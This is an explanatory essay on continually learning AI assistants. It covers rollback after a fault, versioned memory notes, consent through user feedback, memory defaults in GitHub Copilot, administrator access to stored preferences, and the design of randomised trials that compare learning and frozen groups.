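An assistant that keeps learning is harder to restore after a fault. If it updates every five hours, a fault that goes unnoticed for two days may have influenced nine later versions. The developer has to restore the old weights and keep feedback from the faulty period out of later training. A memory system should also record which version wrote each note, so that a rollback can remove notes from faulty versions without deleting the user's own instructions.

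Users may not realise that their reactions train the product. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) examined feedback tools in 32 AI products and found unclear wording, poor transparency and little attention to what users gain from responding. Pressing the thumbs-down button is therefore weak evidence that someone has agreed to join an experiment. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them throughout their use, and Frik and colleagues suggest that user feedback could help. A company can do this monitoring without training on every conversation.

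Defaults matter because few people change them. GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026) states that individual subscribers can switch the memory off, while administrators decide for members of their organisations. An opt-in trial gives users a clearer choice, but its results apply to people willing to take part. In either case, the tester should randomly divide those who have agreed into groups. Comparing people who switched learning on with people who declined would confuse the effect of learning with differences between the two groups.

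Personal notes also create a privacy risk within an organisation. According to GitHub's documentation, business administrators can view and delete the preferences that Copilot stores about individual users. An employee who corrects an assistant privately may not expect a manager to read the resulting note. The note is easy to delete, but if a system has trained its weights on the conversation, the surest way to remove the conversation's influence is to retrain an earlier copy without it.

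Users in the frozen group are also at a disadvantage, because they miss any improvements. Urgent security and safety fixes should go to both groups, even though the control is then no longer completely frozen. The tester can record the date of each fix and use the updated copy as the control from then on.
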